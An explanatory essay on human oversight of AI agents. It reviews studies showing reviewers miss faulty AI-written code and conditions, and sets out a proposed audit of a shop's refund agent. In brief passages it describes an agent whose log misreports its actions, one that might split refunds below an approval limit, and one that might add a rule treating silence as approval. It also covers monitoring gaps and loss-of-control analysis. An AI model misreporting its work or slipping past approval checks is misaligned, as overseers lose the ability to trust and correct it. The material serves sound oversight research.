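Specialists have similar trouble with formal specifications. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers looked at short functions, each with a condition that a language model had written to describe the correct output. They recognised 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

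The difference was largest for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, without repeats. The faulty condition rejected the right answer whenever a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this condition noticed the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Explanations in ordinary language did not help these programmers overall. When an explanation left out part of the condition, the programmers were less accurate than with a full explanation and more confident than with none. However, Chen and colleagues found that explanations helped people judge plans, so the effect may depend on the material. Still, an agent's summary of its own procedure could easily leave something out, and reading it would then make a reviewer worse off.

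#### Checks that miss the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people each oversee a coding agent on six short tasks. The instructions warned that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that those checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

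Few of them had skipped the review. The table shows how far they got:

| Stage of the review | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The person did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person fixed it | 26 |

Participants made the other two fixes in other ways, such as by reading the code. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent in general terms to check its work. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds when calculating a customer's balance, but it ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this immediately, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in the hardest one.

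A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the supplied checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast attention fades. If attention does fade this quickly, a manager who has just approved 50 ordinary refunds would find it hard to notice an unusual one.

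Sending more cases to a reviewer could make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that the safest number of referrals is below the maximum. As an invented example, suppose 100 refunds include five wrong ones. If software refers the 20 riskiest to a manager, including four of the wrong ones, and the manager catches 90% of those, the manager stops 3.6 wrong refunds on average. If the software refers all 100 and the manager's catch rate falls to 50%, the average drops to 2.5. The paper reports modelling results and no human study, so it doesn't establish how many approvals a real manager can handle.

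#### What a reviewer needs to see

A better display of an agent's work may save time without improving accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. People missed small but important errors in the agent's step-by-step record. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

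Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research organisation Data & Society, argue that effective oversight requires the person in charge to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. In their view, companies often provide a way to intervene, such as a pause button, without the knowledge and visibility people need to decide when to use it.

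Some of the evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. To find the fault, a reviewer had to see the steps and know why the laboratory averages each fly separately.

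Just reading the steps can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour, longer than many people would need to look up the answer.

### Asking about cases

Many of the reviewers in these studies never looked at a case in which the fault would show. TiCoder, the system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, finds such cases for them:

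1. A language model writes several candidate programs from the user's request, and several tests. Each test has an input and a proposed output.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. It discards the programs that contradict the user's answer, and can then ask about another test.

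To measure how evenly a test divides the programs, the system counts how many pass it and how many fail it:

score = smaller group / larger group

Suppose a model writes five programs for the manager's refund rule. Three apply the €500 limit to the whole refund and two apply it to each item:

| Claim | Programs that ask for approval | Programs that pay at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lamp at €80 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
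| One chair at €620 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two lamps at €300 each | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The system would ask the manager about the two lamps. When the manager answered that this claim needs approval, the system would discard the two faulty programs. The manager wouldn't have to read any code or suspect that anything was wrong.

In the user study, 15 participants each did three short programming tasks, with a different set-up for each task. Every task came with five programs, only one of them correct, and participants had to decide which one, if any, was right.

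| Set-up | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Five programs, no questions | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Two yes-or-no questions first | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Two questions first, and the user supplies the output | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the difference between 40% and 84% is statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with either kind of question.

People found it easier to judge a proposed answer than to work one out. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Some of those who wrote 3 might also have accepted it if the system had proposed it. But in another task, where both proposed outputs were wrong, everyone who was asked yes-or-no questions rejected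 both.

#### Why a case is easier to judge

A reader checking a general rule has to think of a situation in which it fails. "Approval if the price of the item is above €500" looks much like the manager's own instruction, so comparing the two may not raise any doubt. If the manager is asked about a purchase of two lamps at €300 each, they only have to say whether it needs approval, which managers already know how to do.

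Kaufman and colleagues' follow-up interviews with ten programmers partly support this explanation. Participants used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 instances where they judged a condition to be wrong, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. TiCoder gives people the example before they suspect anything. Still, neither study compared answering questions about cases with reading a specification. The people without TiCoder's questions had to read and test five programs, which is a different task from reading a page of refund instructions.

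#### How far the result goes

The study is too small to support much confidence in its exact figures. The reported averages are consistent with 11 correct judgements out of 13 with yes-or-no questions, so two more mistakes would have lowered the result from 84% to 69%. Lahiri describes the participants as 15 professional developers, but the original study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia.

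Fakhoury and colleagues also chose the tests in advance so that each would expose one or two of the faulty programs. Tests in ordinary use might expose none. In a larger experiment, TiCoder raised the accuracy of generated code by about 46 percentage points on average within five questions, but a correct reference program, not a person, answered them. If a real user answers one wrongly, the system discards every correct program.

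The method also depends on the candidate programs disagreeing. If all five applied the limit to each item, they would all pay for the two lamps at once. The score would be 0, and the manager would never see the question.

### Checking every transaction

Auditors who inspect a sample of transactions face a similar problem, because the sample may contain nothing unusual. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi mined the whole log at a global bank and found violations that the bank's own auditors had missed.

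In the same team's work at a European financial firm, 21 of 10,000 order lines had the same person releasing the order and confirming the delivery. If those cases were spread evenly through the log, a random sample of 60 lines would contain none of them 88% of the time.

Checking everything gives auditors far more to look at, though. The European firm's log also had 3,066 lines with no receipt of goods, which could be legitimate. At two minutes each, an auditor would need more than 100 hours to check them. The auditor could finish much sooner by having software remove the lines for which the firm didn't require a receipt, then examining the rest. The auditor would also want to know who had switched the requirement off, since anyone who could do that could hide a missing delivery.

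An audit of the refund agent needs the same kind of sorting. The auditor should test directly for claims above €500 with no approval, since these are always worth the manager's time, while a second look at an order rarely is.

### Can AI help the auditor?

AI systems can help most safely where a person can easily reject a bad suggestion. In TiCoder, for example, a pointless test wastes one question, but the user still decides what the right answer is. A model could also sort deviations into groups for an auditor to sample.

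There is less reason to let a model give the final approval. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment on reviewing finished code, ten models were right only 53% of the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested a harder kind of judgement, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

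Research proposals are much harder to judge than a refund rule, so these scores don't show how well a model would audit the shop. They suggest, though, that a newer model isn't automatically a better judge. The auditor also shouldn't rely on the agent that did the work. Some participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues asked the coding agent to handle the unusual cases or write the tests, which gave them visible checks but no independent view of what might be wrong.

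### An audit of the refund procedure

The manager could audit the agent's refund procedure in six steps. No study here has tested the whole sequence. Some of the steps have experimental support, and others are proposals.

#### List the duties first

Before opening the agent's text, the manager writes down what the original instruction requires:

- refund customers whose goods arrived damaged
- don't refund other claims
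- get a manager's approval before paying any refund above €500

This is also the time to settle what "a refund" means. The manager decides that it covers everything the shop pays on one claim.

Listing the duties first matters because reviewers tend to accept an agent's stated intent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that this affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time. They didn't measure the effect, so this ordering is a sensible but unproven remedy.

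#### Match duties and clauses

The manager then looks for the clause that fulfils each duty, and for clauses that fulfil none:

| Duty in the request | Clause in the procedure | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Refund damaged goods | P: pay the refund | present |
| Refund nothing else | E: examine the evidence of damage | present, but "damage" has no definition |
| Approval above €500 | A: obtain approval if the price of the item is above €500 | present, but the wording differs |
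| None | N: notify the customer | the agent's addition, which the manager accepts |

Ye and colleagues found that linking tests to individual requirements helped models write better specifications. The evidence that this approach helps people is weaker. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around requirements, and it made reviewers faster but not meaningfully more accurate. A hurried manager could mark the third row as correct because both sentences mention approval and €500.

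#### Ask what wrong conduct would pass

For each duty, the manager thinks of ways to break it and checks whether the procedure would allow them:

| Claim | What the manager wants | What the procedure requires |
|---|---|---|
| One chair at €620 | approval | approval |
| Two lamps at €300 each | approval | no approval |
| One lamp at €480, plus €40 for delivery | approval | no approval |
| One lamp at exactly €500 | no approval | no approval |
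| One chair at €620, and the manager is away | wait | approval, but it doesn't say what to do without a reply |

The second and third rows show that the limit is wrong, and the last shows a gap in the instructions. This step has the best experimental support, from TiCoder and from the reviewers who found hidden defects by testing a specific risk. But those reviewers often failed to think of the right test, so the manager could ask a colleague or a separate model for more cases.

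#### Replay past runs

The payment for the two lamps complies with the original procedure, so the manager corrects the limit and has software compare every past run with the corrected version. The software should also add up the payments on each claim and list every total above €500 that lacks an earlier approval. The bank field study supports checking all transactions, although it studied purchasing by people, not agents.

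#### Compare the log with the bank's records

Every payment in the agent's log should appear in the bank's records with the same amount, and every refund in the bank's records should appear in the log. Adding up the bank payments for each customer and order can reveal a refund that the agent split into several payments. Approvals need a similar check against the manager's own account of what they approved.

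In one of the browser studies, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items. None of the studies here measured how many faults people would catch by comparing logs with outside records.

#### Review every amendment

The agent might later add a sentence such as "if the manager doesn't reply within a day, treat the refund as approved". The manager should compare each change with the list of duties and rerun all the test claims, including the one in which the manager is away. The shop should also keep the old version and record who accepted the new one, and when. This step is also a proposal, based on the way small revisions can accumulate. The studies here don't show how well managers keep it up.

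### Who can stop the agent?

An audit achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it. Carlucci and colleagues, researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, looked for such weaknesses by modelling a generic AI company whose coding agents change the company's own software. They used three methods of safety analysis designed for systems in which accidents can happen without any single part failing. Help Net Security reported on their analysis.

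The public documents named no owner for several important tasks, including keeping access policies up to date, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the system. They named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these roles without publishing them. A shop could have the same gap if a supervisor is allowed to add new products to the agent's work but nobody on the weekend shift is allowed to suspend it.

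Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest a result. Those people also need training, and time within their normal duties to do this work. Otherwise, they may take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

Monitoring can correctly flag a problem too late to prevent it. AI companies say some of their monitoring happens after an agent's session ends, so a reviewer may have already accepted a change by the time a warning arrives. In the shop's case, a daily report of unapproved refunds would arrive after the money had been paid out. The shop has to check for approval before it pays a refund, and it can then use the report to find weaknesses in that check.

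Safeguards can also weaken together through routine. Staff grant exceptions to save time, remove alerts that haven't found anything, and review more work in the same number of hours. Each decision may be reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressures, so a fault that gets past one safeguard becomes more likely to get past the others. A model upgrade can suddenly have a similar effect if the monitoring was designed around the old model. And as agents write more of the tests and documentation, their mistakes can become part of the standard for judging later work.

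Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time between an alert and a response, each reviewer's workload, and the number and age of exceptions. The shop could also occasionally submit an invented claim with a known fault to see whether anyone still notices.

The analysis describes work as imagined, because the researchers had only public documents and no operating data. They used language models to suggest some of the possible failures, and they haven't confirmed that any of the patterns occur in practice.

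#### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must log events automatically, and their design must let people understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must normally keep the logs for at least six months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so organisations have to check which duties already apply to them. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, though the shop would still have to keep ordinary accounting records.

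California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks. Carlucci and colleagues point out that current AI regulation doesn't generally require data on whether safeguards still work from month to month. They propose that companies publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since details of the gaps in monitoring could help an attacker.
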